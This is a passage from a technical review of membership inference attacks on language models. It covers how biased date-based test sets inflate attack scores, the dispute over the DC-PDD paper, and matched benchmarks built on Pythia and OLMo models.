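where d measures the distance and r is the largest distance allowed. Setting r to zero gives the exact definition. The choice of d matters at least as much as r. If d counts changed words, "the company made a profit" is very close to "the company made a loss", while a thorough paraphrase is far away. If d measures similarity of meaning, the paraphrase is close, but so is another journalist's independent report of the same event.

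Tao and Shokri build an attack around this kind of definition. The attacker tests whether the model trained on any text in a range, such as all texts within a certain distance of a document, by sampling texts from the range and combining their membership scores. A range can also consist of everything one person wrote, so that the attack tests for an author rather than a single text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* instead tests whether the model trained on information about a particular entity. The attacker repeatedly questions the model about the entity and measures how well the answers agree, assuming they will agree more if the model has learned about it.

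The best definition of membership depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital may care about any text that reveals a patient's diagnosis. A copyright holder may care about paraphrases because, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, copyright concerns protected expression rather than exact duplication. Broader definitions don't make the tests reliable, however. Mangaokar and colleagues found that planting suitable texts in the training data can reverse a test's result under these definitions too.

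### The case for the exact definition

The exact definition lets anyone with the training data check whether a text is a member without choosing a distance measure or a cut-off. It also fits the membership game, in which chance alone decides which texts the model trains on. With a broader definition, researchers would have to include or leave out all of a text's near-copies together, which are hard to find in a web-scale corpus.

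Some claims also depend on the exact document. A publisher who alleges that a developer copied its licensed archive needs to show that the model trained on that archive, not just on similar articles from elsewhere. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the exact text leaves some additional trace in a language model. When near-duplicates were already in the fine-tuning data, an attack could still tell whether the exact article was there too, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with only 0.52 for image classifiers.

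The attacker can use this additional trace only if they know about the near-duplicates. Liu, Liu and colleagues made the loss attack's threshold strict enough to account for near-duplicates, which reduced the false positive rate on articles that have them from 88% to 5%. But the attack then identified only 17% of members with near-duplicates, down from 99%, and none of the members without them, down from 34%.

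Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state whether they are testing for an exact text or for a group of similar texts. Auditors who can't rule out near-duplicates should give no verdict on the exact text, but may still report that the model trained on something similar. In the news experiment, an attack could detect the presence of near-duplicates with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers say that auditors need other evidence, such as access logs or the training data itself, to prove that a developer used a particular document.

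## How biased test sets make attacks look successful

Several attacks reportedly reach AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9 or more on pre-trained models, which is hard to reconcile with such weak traces. Many of these results come from test sets with a distribution shift, meaning that members and non-members differ in a way that training didn't cause. The most common difference is age. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers often use old articles as members and articles written after the model's training data ends as non-members. An attack that detects whether a text is new will then appear to detect whether the model trained on it.

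### A perfect score from a model that learned nothing

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 1,999 words. In every context, it assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to each of the 999 words found in a small 2016 dictionary, and 1/1,000,000 to each of the other 1,000. A developer runs some news reports from 2015 through the training program but accidentally sets the learning rate to zero, so the weights never change. The reports are members of the training set, but the model contains no information about them.

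An attacker computes the loss on three of these reports and on three reports from 2023, all ten words long.

| Report | Status | Words missing from the 2016 dictionary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, 2015 | Member | 0 | 6.91 |
| Election, 2015 | Member | 0 | 6.91 |
| Cup final, 2015 | Member | 0 | 6.91 |
| Vaccines, 2023 | Non-member | 1 | 7.60 |
| Remote work, 2023 | Non-member | 2 | 8.29 |
| Chatbots, 2023 | Non-member | 3 | 8.98 |

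Every member has a lower loss than every non-member, so the AUC is 1. If the attacker replaced the 2023 reports with 2015 reports that the developer had left out and that also used only dictionary words, all six losses would be 6.91. The AUC would be 0.5, because each tie counts as half.

With a real model, the shift adds to whatever trace there is. In the two-curve model, the gap between the two groups becomes

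d = (average trace + average shift) / standard deviation of the scores

where the shift is how much higher the non-members' average loss would be than the members' if the model had trained on neither. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a trace of 0.05, the AUC is 0.528. A shift of 0.3 raises it to 0.69, although the model has retained no more about its members than before.

### Why WikiMIA seemed reasonable

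The best-known date-based test set is WikiMIA, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues built when they introduced Min-K%. Its members are excerpts from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and its non-members come from event pages from after 1 January 2023. It has 776 excerpts of 32 words, but only 82 of 256 words.

This design lets researchers test almost any model trained between those dates, even if its developer discloses nothing. Many developers train on Wikipedia, so an old page is probably a member, and a page written after training can't be one. Wang and colleagues call the approach "reasonable at first glance" because the dates separate members from non-members. But pages about events nearly always mention when the events happened, so the dates also appear in the text.

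### The same members with newer non-members

Duan and colleagues measured how much a date gap between members and non-members can raise an attack's AUC. They again used the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile and took members from the Pile's Wikipedia pages, which date from before March 2020. They then replaced the usual non-members, held-out pages from the same period, with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table gives the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model.

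| Attack | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |

Only the non-members changed, so the higher scores can't come from the model memorizing its members better. If the scores roughly follow the two-curve model, the gap for the reference attack grew from 0.28 to 1.17 standard deviations, so about three-quarters of its apparent success on the newer articles came from the shift. For the plain loss attack, the share was about nine-tenths.

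The reference attack may have gained so much because its reference model, StableLM, came out in 2023. If StableLM trained on newer web pages than Pythia did, it would predict the 2023 articles relatively well. Subtracting StableLM's loss from Pythia's would then widen the difference between old and new text instead of correcting for it.

The newer articles also shared less wording with the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences occurred in the Pile, compared with roughly a third for held-out pages from the same period as the training data. In a similar test on scientific papers, attacks generally improved as the non-members' dates got later. Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the exact test sets of earlier papers, so they leave open whether dates explain all of the earlier success.

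### Guessing membership without the model

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests how well attacks can guess membership from the text alone, without using the target model. The paper calls these blind attacks, and they serve as a baseline for attacks that use the model. On a fair test set, a blind attack should do no better than chance.

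They describe three kinds of bias that let blind attacks succeed:

- Temporal shift: the members are older than the non-members.
- Biased replication: researchers try to collect non-members in the same way as the developer collected the members, but small differences in procedure leave marks in the text.
- Distinguishable tails: the two sets look alike on average, but some unusual texts are still easy to classify.

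The blind attacks are simple. One extracts the dates in a text and predicts "member" if they all fall before a cut-off. Another trains a classifier on word counts from 80% of the texts and tests it on the remaining 20%. A third searches part of the data for short sequences that are much more common in members than in non-members, then predicts "member" for any held-out text that contains one.

The table compares these with the best published attack on each of eight test sets. TPR is the true positive rate at the stated false positive rate.

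| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia set | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Duan and colleagues' scientific papers | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Scientific papers, all earlier dates against March 2023 | TPR at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
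| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, checking only the dates in the text identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, more than the best published attack. For the scientific papers of all dates, Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

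Other clues were unrelated to the texts' subject matter. The Project Gutenberg set had only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members were similar in age. But the online library added the non-members later, after changing the format of the information at the front of each book. For example, some web links ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones. In LAION-MI, a test set for image generators, the non-members' captions were machine translations into English. The translation program couldn't produce certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, so any caption containing one of them had to belong to a member.

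The results are less one-sided than they appear in the table. Three of the eight margins are very small, including 2.7% against 2.5%. When Das and colleagues made sure that no BookMIA author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880. Without the formatting clues, their blind attack on the Gutenberg books found 16.6% of members, slightly fewer than the best attack's 18.8%. But a blind attack can cast doubt on a test set even if it scores lower than the best attack. If guessing from the text alone gives an AUC of 0.80, then 0.5 is no longer the right baseline for an attack that also uses the model.

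### How widespread the problem was

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in the same week, in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They reviewed the literature and found at least ten new attacks tested on data collected after the model's release. They then trained a word-count classifier on each of the six such test sets they could get, some in more than one version.

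Their classifier was a random forest, which averages the votes of many small decision trees. It used only words that appeared in at least 5% of the training documents. They trained it on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest.

| Test set | AUC from word counts alone | Some of the most useful clues |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 words | 0.988 | Years |
| WikiMIA, 128 words | 0.994 | Years, "was" |
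| BookMIA | 0.937 | "upon", contractions such as "didn't" |
| Project Gutenberg, full books | 0.997 | "ebook", "online" |
| Project Gutenberg, middle 80% of each book | 0.889 | Older spellings such as "mediæval" |
| Scientific papers | 0.690 | Years, "prove" |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 0.596 | "training", "github" |
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.612 | "magnetic", "people" |

(Elsewhere, Meeus and colleagues give 0.97 for the full Gutenberg books.)

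These clues are difficult to remove. Cutting the first and last tenth of each Gutenberg book removed most of the library's standard text, but the AUC was still 0.889. Abstracts rarely contain dates, but changes in research topics still helped the classifier. The classifier was also very simple. A stronger one might score higher, still without using the language model, so an AUC near 0.5 wouldn't prove that a test set was unbiased.

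Researchers had also used such sets to judge whether watermarking protects privacy and whether a model has "unlearned" some of its data. Meeus and colleagues warn that these studies may have reached false conclusions too.

### What a blind baseline doesn't prove

A successful blind baseline shows that a test set contains a shortcut, but a particular attack may be detecting something else. Word-count classifiers also have an advantage over attacks such as Min-K%, because they are trained on labelled texts from the same test set. An attack could therefore detect some real effect of training even if it scores lower than a blind classifier.

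Telling old text from new can also be useful. Duan and colleagues call it "a realistic inference game with practical implications", though not the standard membership game. For instance, someone could estimate when a developer stopped collecting data by finding the month from which the model predicts news articles less well. But this doesn't help a newspaper find out whether the developer collected its article from 2015, because the newspaper already knows the article's date, and that date is the same whether or not the developer collected it.

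Researchers can separate the two explanations by varying membership and date one at a time:

| Comparison | If the attack detects only training | If the attack detects only age |
|---|---|---|
| Old members against old non-members | AUC above 0.5 | AUC of 0.5 |
| Old non-members against new non-members | AUC of 0.5 | AUC above 0.5 |

An attack that detects both would score above 0.5 in each comparison. Researchers should also run a blind classifier on the first comparison to check for any remaining difference between the groups.

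### The dispute over a prize-winning attack

Researchers made both comparisons in a dispute over Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, which won a best paper award at EMNLP 2024, a major conference on language processing. The paper introduced an attack called DC-PDD, which aims to correct Min-K%'s tendency to mistake texts full of common words for members. For each token, it computes

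αₜ = −p(xₜ) · log f(xₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is the probability that the target model assigns to the token given its context, and f(xₜ) is the token's frequency in a large public corpus. A rare token that the model predicts confidently gets a high value. The attack caps each value, usually at 0.01, and averages the values over the first appearance of each distinct token. A high average suggests that the document was in the training data.

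For a token with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, −log f is 11.5, so the value reaches the limit of 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of about 1 in 1,150. Even for a very common token, a probability of about 1 in 300 is enough. Because of this limit, the score depends mostly on the number of tokens in the text to which the model gives an extremely low probability. These would often include names and terms coined after the model's training data ends.

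Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack, DC-PDD, on WikiMIA, BookMIA and their own new set, PatentMIA. PatentMIA has 5,000 excerpts from Chinese patents published before 2023 and 5,000 from patents with a priority date (usually the first filing date) after 1 March 2024. On this set, DC-PDD had an AUC of 0.699 against Baichuan-13B and 0.689 against Qwen1.5-14B, compared with 0.643 and 0.637 for Min-K%. The five limitations of the method listed in the paper don't include the date gap between the two groups of patents.

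Maini and Suri (2025), in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, then tested DC-PDD on models trained on the Pile. They first compared Wikipedia pages from the Pile's training set with pages from its validation set, so the two groups came from the same period. Next, they compared the validation pages with WikiMIA's recent pages. The models had trained on neither group, so an attack that detects only whether a model trained on a page should have an AUC of 0.5. The table also gives the AUCs that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues originally reported on WikiMIA.

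| Target model | Original result on WikiMIA | Members and non-members from the same period | Old and new non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | Not reported | 0.492 | 0.689 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.698 | 0.542 | 0.667 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 0.766 | 0.600 | 0.637 |

DC-PDD performed worst on the smallest model when there were members to detect, and best on that model when there were none. For Pythia, the AUC with no members was almost as high as the original AUC.

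The two-curve model gives a rough estimate of how much each effect contributed. For Pythia, an AUC of 0.542 corresponds to a gap of 0.15 standard deviations, and 0.667 to a gap of 0.61. These add up to 0.76, close to the 0.73 for the original result. By this estimate, about a fifth of the attack's apparent success came from membership. For GPT-NeoX, the gaps are 0.36 and 0.50, so membership accounts for a larger share. Their sum of 0.86 falls short of the original 1.03, and the comparisons used different texts, so neither estimate is precise.

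DC-PDD was not unusually prone to this error, since the plain loss attack also had AUCs of 0.636 to 0.671 on the texts that weren't members. On the matched Wikipedia pages with Pythia, Maini and Suri quote AUCs of 0.526 for the loss attack, 0.536 for zlib and 0.618 for a reference model, so DC-PDD's 0.542 was about average.

Maini and Suri's experiments have two weaknesses. The old and new non-members differed in subject as well as date, because WikiMIA contains only event pages while the Pile's validation set covers all of Wikipedia. Maini and Suri also report no experiment on PatentMIA, so they base their case against the benchmark on the Wikipedia results and PatentMIA's similar use of dates. A word-count classifier trained on the patents would test that case directly.

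PatentMIA may have another bias. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after its priority date, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected their non-members within about six months of the cut-off. These patents must have been published unusually quickly, so they may differ in type from the members.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. DC-PDD outperformed the other attacks on the same patents, which they could cite in its defense, but if age affects every score, the ranking may only show which attack responds most strongly to age. In a short note on the dispute, the UVA Security Research Group calls this "distribution inference, not necessarily membership inference".

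### Ways to build a fairer test

Meeus and colleagues recommend choosing the model's training texts at random. The simplest way is to use a model whose developer set aside a random test split before training, such as one trained on the Pile. Researchers then have to keep the split unchanged, since removing non-members that overlap with the training data can create a new bias. Das and colleagues also suggest using models trained on random samples of a larger pool of web text, such as the DataComp-LM models. Non-members can come from the rest of the pool if researchers apply the same quality filter that the developer used on the training data.

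Another option is to insert artificial texts into the training data. The developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, included "copyright traps", unusual sequences generated by another language model, LLaMA-2. Meeus and colleagues ran existing attacks on 500 traps and 500 non-members, which were generated in the same way but not used in training. An attack that used LLaMA-2 as its reference model had an AUC of 0.542 for traps repeated 10 times, 0.617 for 100 repetitions and 0.704 for 1,000. The word-count classifier, a blind baseline, scored 0.543, with a standard deviation of 0.037, so the attack did no better than the baseline on traps repeated 10 times. Such odd sequences may also be easier to detect than ordinary documents.

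Researchers can also fine-tune a model on a random half of a set of texts and use the other half as non-members. This test is fair and takes little compute, but it is weak evidence about pre-training, where each text leaves a much weaker trace.

None of these methods works for finished models with secret training data. For those models, Meeus and colleagues borrow a technique from economics, regression discontinuity, which compares cases just before and just after a cut-off. They tested it on OpenLLaMA, a model with public training data, using scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Their word-count classifier's AUC was 0.534, down from 0.690 for papers from a wider range of dates, and the attacks also did little better than guessing.

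Even one month leaves some difference. In a similar comparison, Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and the conference deadline was 8 March. The method also requires the exact date the training data ends and plenty of texts from just before and after it. That is feasible for news articles but much harder for novels.

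Another option is to keep a biased test set and require attacks to beat the blind baseline. On WikiMIA, counting words already gives an AUC of about 0.99, which leaves so little room for improvement that an attack could detect a real trace of training and still not beat the baseline.

### Attacks published in 2026

Researchers still use date-based test sets. Yi and Li tested their attack in January 2026 on WikiMIA, on a new set called WikiMIA-25, and on the version of MIMIR from which Duan and colleagues had removed overlapping non-members. AttenMIA averaged an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA's 32-word excerpts, where word counts alone give 0.988. G-Drift's test also relied partly on dates.

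*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, August 2026) used WikiMIA for its main membership test. Its attack measures how the probability of each token changes when the model is given more or less of the preceding text. A regression then learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate membership. The better of the attack's two versions had AUCs of 0.953 to 0.983 on five models, compared with 0.765 to 0.871 for ReCaLL, the best older attack.

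Sun and Cai call WikiMIA's labels "proxy" labels based on creation dates. They trained the regression on 80% of the excerpts and tested it on the rest, so it could learn any pattern in the probabilities that separates pages from before 2017 from pages from after 2022. The AUC was nearly as high for Pythia with 1 billion parameters (0.953) as with 12 billion (0.966), though larger models usually retain much more about individual texts. Excerpts of different lengths may also come from the same page, so the random splits could put parts of one page in both the regression's training and test data.

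ReCaLL's high scores on WikiMIA may have a similar explanation, since the scores depend heavily on the choice of prefix. A prefix made of event pages from 2023 should help the model predict other event pages from 2023, whether or not it trained on the older pages.

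## What happens on matched test sets from Pythia and OLMo

Pythia is one of the few model families that allow a fair test, because its developers published the training data, a held-out split, the training order and regular snapshots of the models. Researchers can tell which texts a model had seen by a given step, choose a snapshot from the end of the first epoch, and search the whole training set for near-copies of a non-member. Because they know which texts are members, they can also use those labels to choose an attack's settings, such as k or the reference model.

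A newspaper that suspects a commercial developer of training on its article has no confirmed members and no snapshots, and it can't measure how often an attack on that particular model is wrong. Pythia also favours the attacker because its largest model trained on far less text per parameter than recent models do, so each text should leave a stronger trace. Only Pythia's modest size may make it harder to attack, since larger models retain more.

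### Five attacks on seven kinds of text

Duan and colleagues ran the standard early test under these conditions. They attacked Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, taking members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split. For models trained on the deduplicated Pile, they used the snapshot at step 99,000, after about one pass through the data. They also removed any non-member that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training data. The table gives the AUC for the largest model trained on the deduplicated Pile.

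| Source | Loss | Reference model | Min-K% | Zlib | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| Scientific papers | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 |
| Hacker News | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.475 |
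| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 |

Outside GitHub, no attack had an AUC above 0.582 on any model trained on the deduplicated Pile. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks identified fewer than 3% of members. They did slightly better on models trained on the full Pile, where the reference attack's AUC exceeded 0.6 on Wikipedia for the two largest models.

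The reference attack's AUC of 0.558 on the whole Pile isn't due to chance, because the test used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The AUC also rises steadily with model size, from 0.511 at 70 million parameters, as expected if the attack detects memorisation. So the largest model retains some information about its members, but far too little to identify an individual one. Against the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the reference attack had an AUC of 0.549 and correctly identified 1.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

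On the mathematics problems, most AUCs are below 0.5, which means the attacks tended to score non-members as slightly more likely to be members. The loss attack had nearly the same AUC at every model size, from 0.492 for the smallest to 0.485 for the largest. Every model was tested on the same 2,000 texts, so if the non-members happened to be slightly easier than the members, they were easier for all the models.

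Other open models gave similar results. Most AUCs were below 0.55 against GPT-Neo, an older model family trained on the Pile. The four attacks that Duan and colleagues tried on the first OLMo models, which trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, had AUCs of 0.463 to 0.501 on Reddit posts and 0.479 to 0.520 on web text from C4. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo was no easier to attack than the 1-billion-parameter one. Duan and colleagues suspect that the difference in size no longer matters with so much training data.

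Newer attacks didn't change this. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 attacks, including five recent ones, on the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and all the sources above except GitHub. The AUCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539. With 500 texts of each kind, random guessing can reach about 0.54. They also tried two attacks that combine evidence across a whole scientific paper, which did barely better than guessing.

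### Why GitHub looks like an exception

The AUC of 0.69 probably doesn't mean that models memorise code more than prose. If it did, attacks on the smallest model should do much worse than attacks on the largest. But the zlib attack already had an AUC of 0.648 on GitHub with the 70-million-parameter model, which retains very little about individual texts. With that model, the attacker also identified 13% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

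Duan and colleagues attribute this to their own filter, which removed non-members with more than 80% overlap with the training data. The filter had little effect on most sources, but on GitHub it removed many typical files and left unusual ones. Code is full of copyright notices, standard function definitions and HTML tags, so most ordinary files share a lot of wording with the training data. One of the files that remained is a news report in Burmese, from a repository of language resources. The filter was not applied to members, so they still included all the ordinary files, which any competent model predicts better than text like the Burmese report.

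This also explains why the attacks caught so many GitHub members at a low false positive rate. The filter removed the non-members that would have had the lowest losses. That left few non-members at the top of the ranking, so an attacker could flag many of the most predictable members before reaching a non-member.

Meeus and colleagues checked this explanation with the word-count classifier they had used to expose flaws in date-based test sets. They ran it on texts drawn directly from the Pile's splits and on two filtered versions of Duan and colleagues' test sets.

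| Source | No extra filter | At most 80% overlap in 13-word sequences | At most 20% overlap in 7-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| Scientific papers | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| Hacker News | 0.488 | 0.497 | Not available |
| GitHub code | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

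Without the filter, the classifier can't separate GitHub members from non-members. With the mild filter, its AUC is 0.679, almost the same as the loss attack's in the earlier table. The mild filter does little harm outside GitHub, so Meeus and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the mildly filtered sets, except GitHub.

The strict filter biases nearly every source. On biomedical papers, the best attack on the 12-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.792 after strict filtering, while counting words had an AUC of 0.783. On GitHub, the figures were 0.908 and 0.860. The gap was wide only for Wikipedia (0.677 and 0.580) and web pages (0.644 and 0.539).

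### Deduplicating only one side

Removing duplicates can cause a similar bias. Suppose the Pile had 1,000 copies of a legal notice, and one landed by chance in the held-out set, which is about a thousandth of the size of the training set. The notice then makes up about the same share of both sets. If the developer deduplicates only the training set, each set has one copy, and a random non-member is now about 1,000 times as likely to be the notice as a random member. Because the notice is easy to predict, this makes non-members look more like members and lowers an attack's AUC.

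Researchers can try to fix this by removing held-out texts that also occur in the training set. The notice then disappears from the non-members but remains among the members, which raises the AUC instead. Wang and colleagues point out that the problem is the order of the steps. A developer would have to deduplicate the whole corpus before splitting it, which nobody can do for a model that has already been trained.

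They cite the word-count AUC of 0.86 as evidence for this kind of bias, but that figure comes from the strict overlap filter, which removes far more than duplicates. The unfiltered and mildly filtered columns suggest that the bias in Pythia's splits is small for most sources. Word counts can miss subtler differences, though, so a better split would still be useful.

### Splitting the training data at step 97,000

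Wang and colleagues built a matched test set in June 2026 for their benchmark, CheckMIABench. Before training, a developer cuts the corpus into sequences of equal length and shuffles them, so chance decides when the model processes each one. If we stop training partway, the sequences the model has already processed are members, and the rest are non-members. Both groups come from the same deduplicated pool.

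For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the deduplicated models at step 97,000. They sampled members from earlier steps and non-members from the next 1,500 steps, which take the model to about the end of its first epoch. They couldn't sample non-members from later steps because the second epoch repeats texts from the first.

They first checked the split with blind classifiers, trained on 4,000 texts of each kind and tested on another 1,000. The inputs were word counts, weighted word counts, and two types of numerical summary that capture some of a text's meaning. For each type of input, they trained three kinds of classifier and reported the best. The reported AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505, so none of the classifiers found a usable difference.

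They then ran six attacks, including MoPe, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how they affect the loss on the text. For OLMo 7B, they used the snapshot at step 400,000 and took non-members from the training data for steps 401,000 to 452,000. The table gives the AUC for the smallest and largest Pythia models in the test and for OLMo.

| Attack | Pythia, 70 million | Pythia, 2.8 billion | OLMo, 7 billion |
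|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Min-K% | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| Zlib | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| ReCaLL | 0.490 | 0.498 | 0.521 |
| MoPe | 0.487 | 0.493 | Not tested |

Across all five Pythia models, the AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. MoPe looked better at a 1% false positive rate, where it caught 2.5% of the 70-million-parameter model's members. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack that guessed at random would do that well about once in 200 tries. But Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of attack and model, and MoPe caught only 0.6% of members with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which should have been easier to attack.

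These results don't rule out a small trace of membership. The standard error of each AUC is about 0.013, so the test can't distinguish a true AUC of 0.51 from guessing. Duan and colleagues measured roughly 0.51 for the loss, zlib and Min-K% attacks on the whole Pile with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. A test would need about 6,700 member texts and 6,700 non-member texts for an AUC of 0.51 to lie two standard errors above 0.5.

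CheckMIABench also has no attack that uses a reference model, and no Pythia model larger than 2.8 billion parameters. In Duan and colleagues' earlier tests, the highest AUC on the whole Pile came from the reference attack on the 12-billion-parameter model, so that result can't be checked against Wang and colleagues' results.

The split may also make the task a little harder than it looks. A long document fills several training sequences, and the shuffle can put some of them before step 97,000 and others after it, so the model may have trained on the first half of a report whose second half counts as a non-member. The members are also 48,500 steps old on average, so the model has had time to forget many of them. That age is realistic, because most of a finished model's training texts are old too.

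### Matching members to non-members in OLMo 2

For OLMo-Detect, released in October 2026, Shi, Xiang and colleagues selected members and non-members to resemble each other instead of relying on chance. Their nine test sets cover all three stages of OLMo 2's training.

Shi and colleagues first collected the non-members from held-out data or from parts of the original sources that OLMo 2's developers hadn't used. They discarded any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occurred anywhere in the training data. The remaining candidates had an average overlap of 5.3%.

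In some sources, the developers had excluded low-quality texts, so a random sample of the excluded texts would be of lower quality than the members. Shi and colleagues instead took texts from either side of the cut-off. For web pages, OLMo 2's developers used a quality classifier and kept pages scoring at least 0.01811. The members in the test set score just above this, and the non-members average 0.01809.

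They then searched the training data for a set of members that matched the non-members. The search minimised

JSD(words of members, words of non-members) + difference in dates

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each token occurs in the two sets. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the sets share no tokens. The second term applied only where the texts had dates. The two sets also had to contain the same number of texts, with total lengths within 250 tokens of each other. A program repeatedly swapped texts in and out, and sometimes accepted a worse match so that it wouldn't get stuck. The resulting divergences were 0.01 to 0.15. A word-count classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every test set.

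### Results on OLMo-Detect

Shi and colleagues ran 15 attacks that need no labelled examples on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 across all the attacks. For pre-training data alone, zlib had an AUC of 0.59, and the average across the attacks was 0.55.

Min-K%++, which is meant to improve on Min-K%, did much worse, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.66. Training an attack on labelled examples helped little. A version of CAMIA trained on labelled texts of the same kind reached 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary version, but it fell to 0.61 when trained on the other eight test sets. Someone with a single document of an unfamiliar kind is closer to the second case.

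Larger models were generally easier to attack. The average AUC was 0.56 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.58 for 7 billion, 0.60 for 13 billion and 0.61 for 32 billion. But the labelled version of CAMIA peaked at 0.71 with 13 billion and fell to 0.69 with 32 billion.

These averages combine very different kinds of text. The next table shows results, averaged over the four models, for the eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The solutions in the post-training versions set out their reasoning step by step.

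| Text | Training stage | Average number of copies in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K with reasoning | Post-training | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| MATH with reasoning | Post-training | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Java code | Pre-training | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Web pages | Pre-training | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| Math Stack Exchange | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| Stack Overflow | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.61 |
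| Python code | Pre-training | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Mathematical web pages | Pre-training | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 1.12 | 0.50 |

Without the three sets of curated problems, the averages for the stages are similar, at 0.57 for pre-training, 0.61 for mid-training and 0.55 for post-training. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because most of the test sets are small. The web page set has about 135 texts of each kind after some are set aside for tuning, so an AUC of up to about 0.57 on it would be hard to distinguish from guessing. All four models are tested on the same texts, so averaging over models doesn't remove this error.

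The GSM8K result is too large to be luck, and it also holds for OLMo 3. The five best label-free attacks averaged 0.97 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and 0.99 on the 32-billion-parameter one.

ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, so it separated members from non-members well but got them the wrong way round. The attack relies on a prefix of non-members disturbing the model's predictions more for members. GSM8K problems all have the same rigid format, so the prefix served as worked examples and improved the predictions for members instead. A researcher with labels could reverse the verdicts and get an AUC of 0.90, but the owner of one document wouldn't know that they needed reversing.

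### Why are the mathematics problems so easy to detect?

Neither the training stage nor the number of exact copies explains why attacks do better on GSM8K, because Stack Exchange posts also come from mid-training and have six copies each, but their AUC is 0.61. Length doesn't explain it either, since the GSM8K texts average only about 210 tokens, compared with about 1,450 for the web pages. Nor does the mathematical subject matter, because attacks do poorly on mathematical web pages and forum posts.

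The model may also have trained on rewritten copies of the GSM8K problems. A reworded problem with the same names and numbers could strengthen the trace of the original, as near-copies did in the experiments by Shilov and colleagues. The table counts only exact copies, so it would leave out reworded ones. OLMo 2's post-training used GSM8K again, so the model may have trained on the same problem in at least two forms. If the training data contained many such variants, the attacks would be detecting a group of similar texts, and the AUC would greatly overstate how detectable a single copy is.

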